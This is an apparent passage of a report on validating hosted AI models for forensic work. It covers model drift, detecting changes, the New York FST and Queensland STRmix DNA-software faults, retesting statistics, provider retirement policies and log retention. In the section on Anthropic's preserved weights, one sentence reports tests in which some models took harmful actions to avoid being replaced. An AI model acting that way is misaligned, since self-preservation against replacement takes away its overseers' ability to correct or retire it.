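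Some providers' contracts may also restrict validation. Cohere's terms forbid using its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes", and Together AI has a similar ban. A laboratory that runs several hundred known charts through a model to count the errors is arguably benchmarking it, so it should get written permission before validating it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall also count as restrictions. These clauses threaten a forensic laboratory less, because it does not build models. Still, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause in July 2025, and according to press reports, benchmarking was one of its concerns.

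Abraham and Bucknall's best evidence that the gap is avoidable comes from Replicate, a hosting company. Replicate identifies each deployed model by a content hash, a string of characters calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. Old versions remain available, so a laboratory that wrote the hash in its case notes could request exactly the same files again. The hash is a far more reliable reference than a name, although the user still has to trust Replicate to run the files it identifies, and batching can still vary the answers.

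The scorecard has limits that a lawyer would find quickly. One person scored the companies, and a co-author checked the evidence without rescoring them. The paper gives the number of developers that document changes in a model's behaviour as both three and four. The scorecard also measures only what companies publish, so a low score does not show that a company changes its models carelessly.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reaches the same conclusion from the public documentation of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts). None of them published enough to connect a safety evaluation to the service that customers use. The paper also describes four small tests of these services. In three, behaviour varied with the type of response, the company hosting DeepSeek V3 and the language of the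 request. The fourth repeated requests for 30 days under settings meant to give identical output, and found that behaviour could also vary over time. The paper rightly does not attribute this to any particular mechanism. Batching alone can make temperature-zero answers differ from one day to the next, so the 30-day test shows that users experience instability but not that anyone updated the model.

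This audit covers the same question as the scorecard, for much the same kinds of company, and both describe the missing link as a "chain of custody". They may share authors or data, so it is safer to treat them as one finding with two samples than as independent confirmation.

OpenAI attached a code, called a backend identifier, to each answer to indicate the state of its servers, and Ristea and Mavroudis found that this code varied. From March to May 2026 they sent the same prompt, with the same settings and from the same account, to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 codes. The name with the fewest different codes, a dated snapshot from May 2024, produced 37, and the alias "gpt-4.1" produced 223. OpenAI has never fully explained what the code covers, so a new code might mean only that a different group of servers answered. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated and left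 it out of its newer programming interface, so laboratories are losing this limited evidence of changes.

If the provider cooperates, a stronger check called attestation is possible. The provider runs the model inside a protected area of the hardware, which signs each answer together with a record of the exact weights and settings in use. Any change to them would change the record. Ristea and Mavroudis think this would detect both routine updates and deliberately concealed changes, but it requires suitable chips and a system for managing the signing keys, and no such system yet exists for AI services.

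### Detecting a change from one token

Without the provider's help, an outsider can check a model's answers for signs that it has changed. Comparing the text is unreliable because a service's wording varies even when the model stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues instead use the log probabilities that some services return for each token and its most likely alternatives. These numbers also vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages.

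The tester sends a single letter, "x", and asks for a one-token reply with its list of log probabilities. The tester repeats this several times and averages the log probability of each listed token, then later does the same with a second set of requests. In an invented example, the three most likely tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −2.80 in the first set and −0.55, −1.05 and −2.90 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.10, which average 0.10.

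To check whether the 0.10 gap is more than noise, the tester repeatedly splits all the replies at random into two new groups and recalculates the average gap. If the random groups often differ by 0.10 or more, there is no reason to suspect a change. If they almost never do, the two original sets probably came from different systems.

Chauvin and colleagues tested this method on five open-weight models and 290 versions they had deliberately altered, for instance by training them slightly more or deleting some of their weights. When the method compared the original with an altered model and with an unchanged one, it found a larger gap for the altered model about 92 per cent of the time. The figure was 88 per cent for a test based on 100 algebra questions and 67 per cent for one that compared samples of text. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring with the single letter would cost 14 cents a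 year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

They then monitored 189 real services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Using a high alarm threshold, they found 37 suspected changes in 29 services. All but three involved open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Since no provider confirmed a change, nobody knows how many of the alarms were correct.

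None of OpenAI's own 19 services triggered an alarm. This is the best outside support for the company's promise that, for a pinned model, "we won't make changes that impact the outputs". *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) quotes that promise from OpenAI's documentation. The result also helps to interpret Ristea and Mavroudis's shifting codes. Both groups tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, though in different months, and their results are consistent if most of the changes to OpenAI's servers barely affected the models' outputs.

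An alarm does not show whether the provider replaced the model or only its software, or whether the answers became better or worse. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that performance on a specialised task is unchanged. A request consisting of the letter "x", for example, would almost certainly have missed OpenAI's image bug. A provider could also recognise such an unusual request and return a stored reply. The method also needs log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues could get them from only 23 per cent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic among the providers that offered none in March 2025.

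If a laboratory's provider does return them, the method is cheap enough to run continuously, and its log would be better evidence than an unchanged model name. The laboratory has to start before it needs the result, because it cannot measure a service's past behaviour later.

### Rerunning published studies

Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat earlier work that depended on hosted models. They collected 85 articles that used language models from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Of the 69 that used OpenAI's models, 18 seemed to have published the necessary code and data. Only five of those would run. The team ran each of the five up to 30 times, within a budget of $500, and checked whether the published figures fell inside the range that covered 95 per cent of their own results.

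None of the five studies was fully reproducible. Two were partly reproducible, including one about a tool for reading computer logs, where 25 of 32 published figures fell within the range of the new runs. Most results from the other three could not be reproduced. In the worst case, the published study reported that a model correctly translated 79.9 per cent of a set of Python programs into other languages, but the new runs gave between 46 and 55 per cent.

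OpenAI's updates may not have caused that drop. The study had named only "GPT-4", so the team had to guess which snapshot to use, and they also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs. Either step could have lowered the score. Retired models stopped some of the work completely and affected five of the 18 studies that had looked promising. Missing files and unrecorded software versions affected six each. Of the 85 articles, 35 had published no code or data, and eight did not name the model.

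These researchers' experience suggests that a laboratory's own records will often fail before the provider's model does. In ten of the 18 studies, the published code did not specify a model snapshot. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a 2026 position paper, proposes that researchers attach a short record to any result that relies on a hosted model. The record would include a small set of test requests that others can repeat to check whether the service has drifted, much as laboratories use control charts.

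## How much retesting an update needs

When a laboratory learns that a tool has changed, it must decide how much of the original validation to repeat. Repeating everything is safest but expensive, and developers often say a change is too small to matter. The best evidence on whether they are right comes from DNA-mixture software, because people have run versions with and without a change on the same samples and published the differences.

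### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's medical examiner, whose office runs the city's crime laboratory, built the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to interpret samples containing DNA from two or three people. The program calculated a likelihood ratio at each of 15 positions in the genome (loci) and multiplied the 15 ratios together. The laboratory validated FST on 439 DNA mixtures from known people, and a state commission approved it.

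The laboratory began using FST in April 2011 and took it offline almost immediately. Eugene Lien, a technical leader there, said in a 2017 affidavit that staff had found a mathematical problem in the program that could skew results. According to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, the laboratory recoded part of the program, ran a "performance check" and resumed casework that July. It did not tell the commission or repeat the full validation. Lien said the modification "did not affect the methodology of the program".

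*Quantifying the impact of post-validation modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool* (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019) reports that this check compared the old and new versions on twelve samples. The modified program ignored a locus if the DNA variants found there made up at least 97 per cent of those in any of four reference populations. Nearly everyone would match such a locus, but ignoring it removed evidence in favour of a suspect who did not, and the program did not alert the user. Two of the twelve samples each lost one locus. The laboratory added four samples to its checks in 2013, and none of those lost a locus.

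The first sign of trouble with FST came from a program that college interns built using its published calculations. Clinton Hughes, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society, had recruited them. His colleague Richard Torres recalls that the program matched FST on many of the validation samples and disagreed on others, and that the team could find no mistake in its own code. State judges would not order the laboratory to release FST's code. In July 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered its release to the defence in a gun case, and the defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found the function that dropped loci. Caproni made the code public in October 2017. By then the laboratory had used FST in about 1,350 cases and replaced it with STRmix, a commercial program.

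The change had not come out at an admissibility hearing. Judge Mark Dwyer excluded FST results in 2015, and his later opinion in *People v. Thompson* (2019) lists seven points that scientists had seriously contested before him. The list does not include the change, because the defence did not yet know about it. Most New York trial judges disagreed with Dwyer and admitted FST. Cases involving FST results have also continued since the program went out of use. Chun (2023), in *People v Burrus*, describes a 2022 hearing with eight witnesses about an FST result in a 1980 killing.

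Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, measured the effect by running FST with the function switched on and off. The function dropped data from 104 of the laboratory's own 439 validation mixtures (23.7 per cent). In 36 of 1,245 comparisons with contributors, it changed the laboratory's label for the strength of the evidence, such as "moderate" or "strong". The researchers also compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 non-contributors. In those 28,000 comparisons, the function turned five correct exclusions into false inclusions and four false inclusions into correct exclusions.

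The paper's counts do not fully support its conclusion that the change skewed results towards including innocent people. Of the 115 non-contributor results whose label changed, more than half moved towards exclusion. The paper also contrasts a false inclusion rate of 0.08 per cent with the laboratory's original 0.03 per cent, but all 40 of its mixtures were ones the function had affected. The function added five false inclusions and removed four, so the rate for these mixtures would have been almost the same without it. *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool* (2020), which tested a near copy of FST, found that dropping a locus helped the suspect on average when the locus showed six variants and hurt him when it showed five.

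Even so, the laboratory was wrong to treat the change as minor. It could not have known the effect from two affected samples, and it already had 439 suitable mixtures to rerun. Retesting was harder because FST could not process samples in batches, so Matthews and colleagues had to write scripts to automate it. A laboratory that requires batch processing when it buys software will make every later retest easier.

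### STRmix and the Queensland fault

Validation of the DNA analysis program STRmix missed a fault. Queensland's state laboratory reported a problem case to the developers in December 2014, and the Courier Mail, a Brisbane newspaper, made the fault public in March 2015. The fault could affect a result only when the analyst attributed a DNA mixture to three or four people, one of them already known, such as the victim, and an unknown contributor could have the same profile as the known person. That could happen when the analyst had assumed one person too many. The developers had thought this combination unlikely and had not specifically tested it. They issued a correction within a week.

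Lawyers in *Pickett*, the New Jersey case about access to TrueAllele's code, wrote in their briefs that the fault had produced wrong results in 60 Queensland cases. STRmix replied that it affected only some of the 60, that the laboratory amended 24 statements before the cases reached court, and that the changes were minor. Some of the amended figures were the same as the originals, because Australian laboratories report no ratio above 100 billion.

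STRmix (2016) reports that South Australia found 15 affected calculations among about 17,000 and reissued five statements, while New Zealand found seven profiles that needed further review among about 3,700 and reissued none. The developers had expected the fault to move a ratio about tenfold in either direction, but all 22 original figures had overstated the evidence against the suspect. One South Australian ratio fell from about 13 million to about 500,000, partly because the calculation involves chance. The developers concluded that there were no known false inclusions, and a ratio of 500,000 is still strong evidence. In a weaker case, though, a 25-fold drop could change a lawyer's advice about pleading guilty.

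STRmix's developers now publish every known fault that affects the ratio. By May 2024, their *Summary of miscodes* listed fifteen, with the versions affected, the likely size of the effect and often a fuller report. A defence lawyer who has the version number from a case file can check it against the list in a few minutes. One fault involved a number too large for the program to store. The developers fixed this fault in one series of versions, then accidentally reintroduced it while making the code more efficient. Any retest should therefore include the inputs that exposed past faults, even if the update is unrelated to those faults.

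According to STRmix's reply in *Pickett*, outside experts inspected its code three times and found none of the faults, although some were present. Of the 14 faults known at the time, users or developers noticed three through odd results, and people found the other eleven by repeating part of the calculation separately. Hughes's copy of FST worked in the same way.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a new version makes no errors in *n* tests. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on *p* is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. For 300 tests the limit is 0.99 per cent, and dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer. For 12 tests the limit is 22 per cent. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without an error.

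These limits hold only if the test cases resemble real ones. If the Queensland fault arose in casework as often as it did in South Australia, a validation with 400 randomly chosen calculations would have had about a 30 per cent chance of including at least one affected calculation. Testers can improve the odds by deliberately building unlikely combinations, but the results then no longer give an error rate for ordinary casework.

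Telling a slightly worse version from an equally good one takes many more tests. Suppose the old version misreads 1 per cent of charts and the new one 2 per cent. A laboratory wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If it tests each version on a separate set of charts, the number needed for each is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

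The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen false-alarm rate and detection rate. The laboratory would need about 4,600 charts with known answers, and few laboratories have that many.

Running both versions on the same charts is more efficient, because one set may by chance contain harder charts than the other, and using a single set removes that source of error. The standard method is McNemar's test, which considers only the charts on which the versions disagree. An invented test of 400 charts might give these results:

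| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 377 | 10 |
| Old version wrong | 1 | 12 |

On the same 400 charts, the old version made 13 errors and the new one 22. Both were right or both were wrong on 389 charts, which therefore don't help show which version is better. On the other 11, the new version was wrong 10 times and the old version once. If the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one in error on any of those 11 charts, and a split of 10 to 1 or worse, in either direction, would happen only about 1.2 per cent of the time. The laboratory should conclude that the new version is worse. If the same error counts had come from two separate sets of 400 charts, a difference that large would arise by chance about 12 per cent of the time, and most laboratories would have found no significant change.

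Testing both versions on the same charts requires fewer charts the more their errors overlap. If the new version repeats every old error and adds an equal number of new ones, about 800 charts are enough to distinguish a 1 per cent error rate from a 2 per cent one. If the two versions' errors are unrelated, the laboratory needs about 2,300 charts, half the total needed to test each version on a separate set.

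The FST test produced too few disagreements among true contributors to show a significant difference. The change created three false exclusions and removed one, and even a 4 to 0 split would happen by chance 12.5 per cent of the time. A laboratory that reports "no significant change" from such a test has shown almost nothing. It is better to decide beforehand how much worse a new version may be, and then check that the data rule out a larger decline. For example, if two versions disagreed on nine of 400 charts, with the new one wrong on five and the old one on four, the new one could still plausibly be up to 1.7 percentage points worse. It would pass if the laboratory had set a limit of two points and fail if the limit was one.

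An update can also change the results of particular cases while leaving the error rate the same. FST's five new false inclusions and four removed ones nearly cancel in the average, but they involve different comparisons. A laboratory that finds such changes should examine each result that flipped and past cases with the same features.

### Why open-ended text is harder

When a tool's outputs are numbers, a computer can find every case in which two versions disagree. But two AI transcripts of the same interview nearly always differ somewhere, and a person has to decide which differences are errors. The usual measure for transcripts is the word error rate, which adds up the wrong, missing and extra words and divides by the number of words actually spoken. A missing "um" counts the same as a missing "not". In a 6,000-word interview, dropping the "not" from "I did not hit him" adds less than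 0.02 percentage points to the rate.

The result of a retest can depend on what counts as an error. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a finding by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent between March and June 2023. Much of the drop came from formatting marks that the newer version put around its code. These marks would have broken a program that ran the output automatically, but a person copying out the code would hardly have noticed them.

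People also make mistakes when they prepare official records, so it may be fair to compare an AI tool with them. AAP's *Scandal-hit DNA laboratory audits hundreds of cases* reports that Queensland's state laboratory sent police and prosecutors corrected statements after staff made transcription errors. The state's attorney-general said the errors had not affected any criminal case. A police force that replaces typists with a model should test both on the same recordings before it sets a pass mark.

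A model may get a passage right four times and wrong the fifth. If it fails on a passage one time in ten, five runs have a 59 per cent chance of showing no failure. Extra runs also add less information than extra recordings, because the model tends to get a mumbled answer wrong every time. A hundred recordings run five times give 500 transcripts, but if the correlation between runs of the same recording is 0.5, they give only as much information about the error rate as 167 separate recordings, each run once.

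Serious errors may be too rare to measure. If one interview in 1,000 contains a reversed denial, a test of 300 interviews will probably include none. Testers can instead collect passages in which a small slip would matter, such as denials, names, drug names, times and moments when two people speak at once. A new version that fails on several of these should not go into use, whatever its average error rate. Passing does not show that serious errors are rare in ordinary interviews, so people still need to listen to any passage a case depends on.

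The worry behind Annex 22's rule on test data applies here too. If a provider trained the new version on a public set of recordings, but trained the old version before the set was published, comparing them on that set favours the update. A force can reduce the risk by recording new mock interviews from scripts, so that the correct words are known. It should also get the provider to agree not to train on what the force uploads, because otherwise the test set becomes less trustworthy with each use.

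### Pass marks for each kind of risk

Chishti and colleagues at a Norwegian university propose that a company using a hosted model should group its tests by what could go wrong and set a pass mark for each group. Their example is a model that writes code for business systems. Code that handles a database must pass more than 95 per cent of its tests, including some mandatory ones. Structured data must follow the required format every time, and security checks must find no violations. If a new version misses any mark, the company reviews it before adopting it, even if the overall score has risen.

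An update can reduce a tool's total errors while making it worse on one type of passage. In a hypothetical test of a transcription tool, the old version makes errors in 12 of 200 ordinary passages, three of 50 with names or numbers, and one of 50 with a denial. The new version makes errors in six, three and five passages of the same groups. The total falls from 16 to 14, but the number of denial passages with errors rises from one to five.

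To test the method, Chishti and colleagues wrote 25 prompts in three groups: login and password code, checks on incoming data, and structured output. They ran each prompt three to five times on seven Claude models through Anthropic's chat website and graded the answers partly by hand. Database and login code stayed reliable across models, but structured output did not. One model wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, and another added extra material around its output. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They thought an unannounced infrastructure change might be the cause, but ordinary variation could also explain it, since identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another.

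The trial makes a good case for separate categories, but it is weak evidence that averages hide regressions, because the paper gives no overall scores to compare with the category scores. Some of its comparisons are also between small and large models rather than successive versions of one model. Chishti and colleagues say that they chose their thresholds by intuition and that nobody yet knows how many runs are enough. Requiring perfect results is also less strict than it sounds, because even if all 25 prompts, run five times each, produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be 2.4 per cent, or higher if runs of the same prompt tend to fail together.

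### A retest plan for interview transcripts

As an example, a police force uses a hosted model to transcribe interviews with suspects. It keeps every recording, and an officer checks each transcript. Before adopting the tool, the force prepares 1,000 one-minute test passages with agreed correct transcripts. Of these, 800 are typical of its interviews and 200 are deliberately hard. A passage fails if the transcript changes its meaning. Preparing the correct transcripts takes about 133 hours, at eight minutes of staff time per minute of audio. All the times here are assumptions that a force would need to check in a pilot.

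The amount of testing depends on what changed:

| What changed | What the force does | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that handles sound or text, such as a new login page | Records why, and runs 20 control recordings | 1 hour |
| Something around the model, such as a filter, the audio format or the list of local names | Runs the 200 hard passages and compares them with the old version's stored results | 15 hours |
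| The model itself, or anything the provider does not explain | Runs all 1,000 passages and compares them in the same way | 40 hours |
| The use, such as interviews through an interpreter | Validates again with new recordings of that kind | 170 hours |

Testing on the 800 typical passages would reliably detect a rise in failures from 1 to 2 per cent only if the new version largely repeated the old one's errors, which is likely when poor sound causes most of them. A smaller rise could go undetected at any one update, so the force should borrow the FDA's safeguard and compare each new version with the first one it validated as well as with the last. This takes little extra work because the force has already marked the earlier transcripts.

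In the 40-hour test, software first compares each new transcript with the correct one and sets aside those that match. If 320 of the 800 typical passages differ in more than punctuation, reading them at three minutes each takes 16 hours. Someone also reads all 200 hard passages, which takes ten hours. A second reader spends four hours checking the first reader's decisions without knowing which version produced each transcript. The analysis, report and approval take another ten hours.

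If the provider changes the model every month, the force must also replace some of the test passages, or it will gradually choose settings that suit those particular passages. Replacing 80 a month adds about 11 hours, bringing the total to 51 hours a month, or 612 a year. That is more than a third of a full-time job and, at £40 an hour, costs about £24,500. This might be reasonable for a large force that transcribes thousands of interviews, but a small one would probably spend more on testing than it saved on typing. Forces that use the same tool could share most of the work, as long as each checked the tool on its own recording equipment and local accents.

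Monthly testing also produces more false alarms. A test at the 5 per cent level will wrongly show a version to be worse up to 2.5 per cent of the time, so over twelve updates the force has up to a 26 per cent chance of rejecting at least one that is no worse. It could rerun a failed comparison on a fresh set of passages kept in reserve, provided it had written that rule down beforehand.

Pinning a snapshot and moving to a new one twice a year would cut the retesting to about 100 hours a year, plus the regular control recordings. The vendor could still withdraw the snapshot. If the force had built its system on OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe, it would have to complete a full test of a replacement before the February 2027 shutdown. An alias that changes with two weeks' notice is harder to manage, because the 51 hours of retesting would take about two-thirds of one person's working time in that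 fortnight. If the force misses the deadline, it has to go back to typing transcripts by hand or tell the defence that nobody had tested the version that produced the transcripts.

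## Whether model providers could meet the laboratory rules

A laboratory can organise its own retesting, but it depends on the provider to name versions, announce changes and keep old models running. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory is still responsible for the provider's compliance. On ordinary terms, the provider's policy for retiring models largely determines what a customer gets. The main policies are those of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google Cloud, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting other companies' models.

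| What the rules or a later challenge need | What the companies offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the version | Fixed model names, and a name returned with each answer | Proof that the named model, filters and settings produced the answer |
| Give notice of change | Two weeks to six months before most retirements | Advance notice of changes to the system layer |
| Keep the old version running | Often 12 to 18 months, with a few private arrangements afterwards | A right to keep it until a case ends |
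| Supply validation data | Scores on general tests | Error rates for the laboratory's own task |
| Keep logs | Up to 30 days by default, or nothing under some contracts | Long-term storage, and access to the provider's record of its own changes |
| Accept audit | Outside reports, mainly on security | Inspection by a forensic assessor |
| Retain everything while a conviction can be challenged | Anthropic keeps its models' weights | Customer access to them, and the software around them |

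### Naming the version and announcing changes

Of the laboratory rules, providers come closest to meeting those on version identification. Microsoft promises that once a model on its Foundry service is generally available, its weights stay fixed and security patches to the surrounding software do not affect its outputs. OpenAI makes a similar promise for pinned models, while Anthropic allows for minor differences. Nobody outside the companies can check these promises, but laboratories already take a manufacturer's word for much of what is inside an instrument. An assessor might accept a recorded model name if regular control charts supported it.

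Providers' notice of changes is less satisfactory, because the formal notice periods cover retirements but not smaller changes. Providers can also remove settings, as Anthropic did with the temperature control in the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026. A laboratory whose written method specifies a temperature of zero would have to rewrite and retest the method when it moved to that version.

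A general assurance that a model will remain available may not last long. On 18 September 2026 Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them, but said they would "continue to be served until further notice". Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, shows that Google deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on 2 November. From 1 December it sent requests for 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google released Gemini 4 Argon for general use on 13 October and will start sending requests for it to another model on 15 December, nine weeks later.

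For evidence, this automatic rerouting is worse than a shutdown, because a clerk notices when a request fails but may not notice a normal-looking answer from a version nobody at the laboratory has tested. Google Cloud, which sells the same models through a separate service, is the safer of Google's two services in this respect because it typically returns an error for a retired model.

On 31 March 2026, Microsoft automatically moved standard deployments of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1. Customers can turn automatic upgrades off, but the service then stops working on the model's retirement date. A laboratory should turn upgrades off and record that it has done so.

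### How long a version lasts

| Service | Notice before retirement | How long models last | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; sometimes 2 weeks for previews | 16 months for GPT-5 | Requests fail, but some customers may be able to buy continued access |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | 12 months for Claude Opus 4.1 | Requests fail |
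| Google's Gemini API | 2 weeks for Gemini 4 Argon | 9 weeks for Gemini 4 Argon, 17 months for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google may send requests to another model |
| Google Cloud | Google sets the date once a newer stable version is out | 12 months for the last Gemini 1.5 Pro version | Requests typically fail |
| Microsoft | Date set at launch, with an email at least 60 days before | Usually 18 months | Requests fail, or Microsoft upgrades the deployment |
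| AWS Bedrock | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Until the date on the model's information page, if it has one | Requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement |

Anthropic's notice periods have been getting shorter. In August 2025 its *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice, three times the present minimum. Anthropic now lists the tentative retirement date of each current model as no sooner than a year after release.

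Companies do not always keep to their stated minimums. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although its policy promises six for generally available models. It gave no reason on the page. For Bedrock models launched before 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* promises at least six months between the announcement and the end of service. Yet its table shows that period starting on 10 October 2026 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the London region and service ending five weeks later, on 13 November. That would matter to an English laboratory following the Code's recommendation to keep evidence in UK data centres.

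A model snapshot can remain available from another provider after its developer shuts it down. OpenAI will shut down the April 2025 snapshot of GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, but as of May 2026 Microsoft listed it as available in its US government cloud until 14 October 2027. Moving to Microsoft's cloud would still change the method, because the two companies use different filters with the model. Microsoft also makes a replacement available in the government cloud only about 30 days before the old version retires, which leaves about a month to run the two side by side.

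These periods are short compared with a criminal case. Suppose a laboratory adopts a model on the day Microsoft launches it and spends three months validating it. It also wants the version to remain available for a year after each chart, so that the defence can test it before trial. If the model is available for 18 months, the laboratory can use it in casework for only three. If the model is available for twelve months, the laboratory cannot use it in casework. If the laboratory instead used the 18-month model until its last day, the model would remain available for an average of seven and a half months after each chart.

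Appeals take much longer. Seema Misra, the subpostmaster, waited about eleven years for the Court of Appeal to quash her conviction. A New York jury convicted John Wakefield in 2015, seven years before the state's highest court ruled on the DNA software used against him. A defendant in England and Wales normally has 28 days to seek permission to appeal, but the court can extend that. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, can also send a conviction back to the Court of Appeal at any time. In US federal courts, a defendant has three years from the verdict to seek a new trial based on newly discovered evidence, and some other challenges can come later.

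The Code's 30-year rule covers validation records but not the software itself, so a retired model is a bigger problem for a defendant who wants to test it than for the laboratory's accreditation.

Defendants may lose access to a model before its retirement date. Twelve months after launch, Microsoft closes a model to any account that has never used that version. AWS closes a model to new customers when the notice period begins, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it. A defence expert who opens an account in the thirteenth month may therefore find that only the laboratory can still run the model. The laboratory could let the expert test through its account, but on Bedrock it would have to use the model at least every fortnight to be sure of keeping its own access, and a weekly run of control charts would be enough to do this.

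### Anthropic's preserved weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It cited customers who value a particular model, researchers who want to study old ones, tests in which some models took harmful actions to avoid replacement and, most speculatively, the models' own welfare. It did not give the needs of courts as a reason.

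Keeping the weights does not let customers use them. Anthropic hopes to make old models available again but has set no date. It has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of the chatbot can still select the model, and developers can request API access. Anthropic intends to grant these requests liberally but does not promise similar access to other models.

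The commitment covers weights but not the filters, hidden instructions and server software that ran with them. An old model restored on new equipment might not repeat an answer word for word. A defence expert could still use it to estimate how often it misreads overlapping peaks, because an error rate depends less on exact repetition.

Preserving a model's weights could also help a defendant legally. The *Youngblood* rule on bad faith applies to evidence that no longer exists. If the weights still exist, a lawyer can ask a judge for access to them. The request might fail, because a subpoena normally compels a company to hand over things it has, not to rebuild a service and run tests on it. A laboratory could avoid this dispute if its contract required the provider to run court-approved tests.

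### Logs and the order to keep ChatGPT's outputs

A laboratory that loses a prompt has about a month to recover it from the provider. OpenAI keeps logs from its programming interface for up to 30 days by default, according to its developer guide. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same limit for its interface. Both companies may keep data longer if the law requires it or to deal with misuse.

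Some business customers have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which the provider does not store their prompts and answers. This suits a police force, which should not leave evidence about suspects and victims on an AI company's servers, but it also leaves the force with the only copy. Such agreements have exceptions. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that they do not cover its consumer products, so the laboratory's agreement does not protect a chart that an examiner pastes into an ordinary Claude account. Anthropic also requires 30 days' retention for certain models.

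A court can order a model provider to keep data that it has promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles, and they wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI had not said whether it would preserve them without an order. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered the company to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user's request or a privacy law called for deletion.

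The court refused to reconsider a few days later, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025). OpenAI appealed, calling the order an overreach that conflicted with its promises to users. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered the free and most paid versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API use, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention.

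The two sides then negotiated an end to the duty. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended it as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI must retain what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving logs from accounts linked to website domains that the publishers listed.

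The order is unlikely to help anyone recover a lost prompt. The publishers raised the issue in January and got their order in May, but OpenAI says the data it still holds begins in April, so conversations deleted before then are presumably gone. A defence lawyer usually gets involved later than the publishers did and has no comparable influence on a judge in another court. The order also covered only logs, so it did not oblige OpenAI to keep any model running. If an English officer used ChatGPT that summer and then deleted the conversation, OpenAI no longer has to keep it.

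The laboratory therefore has to build its own archive. OpenAI offers ChatGPT's business customers 13 integrations with outside products, which could copy conversations out as they happen. Some of these products collect documents for litigation. A laboratory should also keep its test materials outside the provider's systems. With about six months' notice, OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its tool for storing reusable prompts and its dashboard for running tests. A laboratory that had kept its validated prompt there would have had to move it.

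### Test data and inspection

Providers do not supply validation data in the forensic sense, and it is hard to see how they could. They publish scores on general tests of knowledge, coding and safety, but these do not give the error rate for reading a toxicology chart from a particular scanner. OpenAI and Anthropic both advise customers to test a replacement model on their own work before switching. This matches the rule that a laboratory must show a method works when its own staff use it, so the lack of validation data from providers is not a serious failing.

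Providers could help more by sharing information that laboratories cannot produce themselves, such as which internal tests were run on the exact snapshot and which kinds of task the model got worse at. They could also give laboratories clear permission to test, since many providers' terms restrict benchmarking.

Providers seem furthest from meeting the audit requirement. Cloud companies commonly pay outside auditors to check their security and share the reports with customers. Those reports may satisfy an assessor that evidence is safe from theft, but they do not establish that the model reading a chart is the one the laboratory tested. A forensic assessor would want to see the provider's records of changes to its servers and perhaps talk to the engineers who made those changes. A company with millions of customers is unlikely to open its offices to every customer's assessors.

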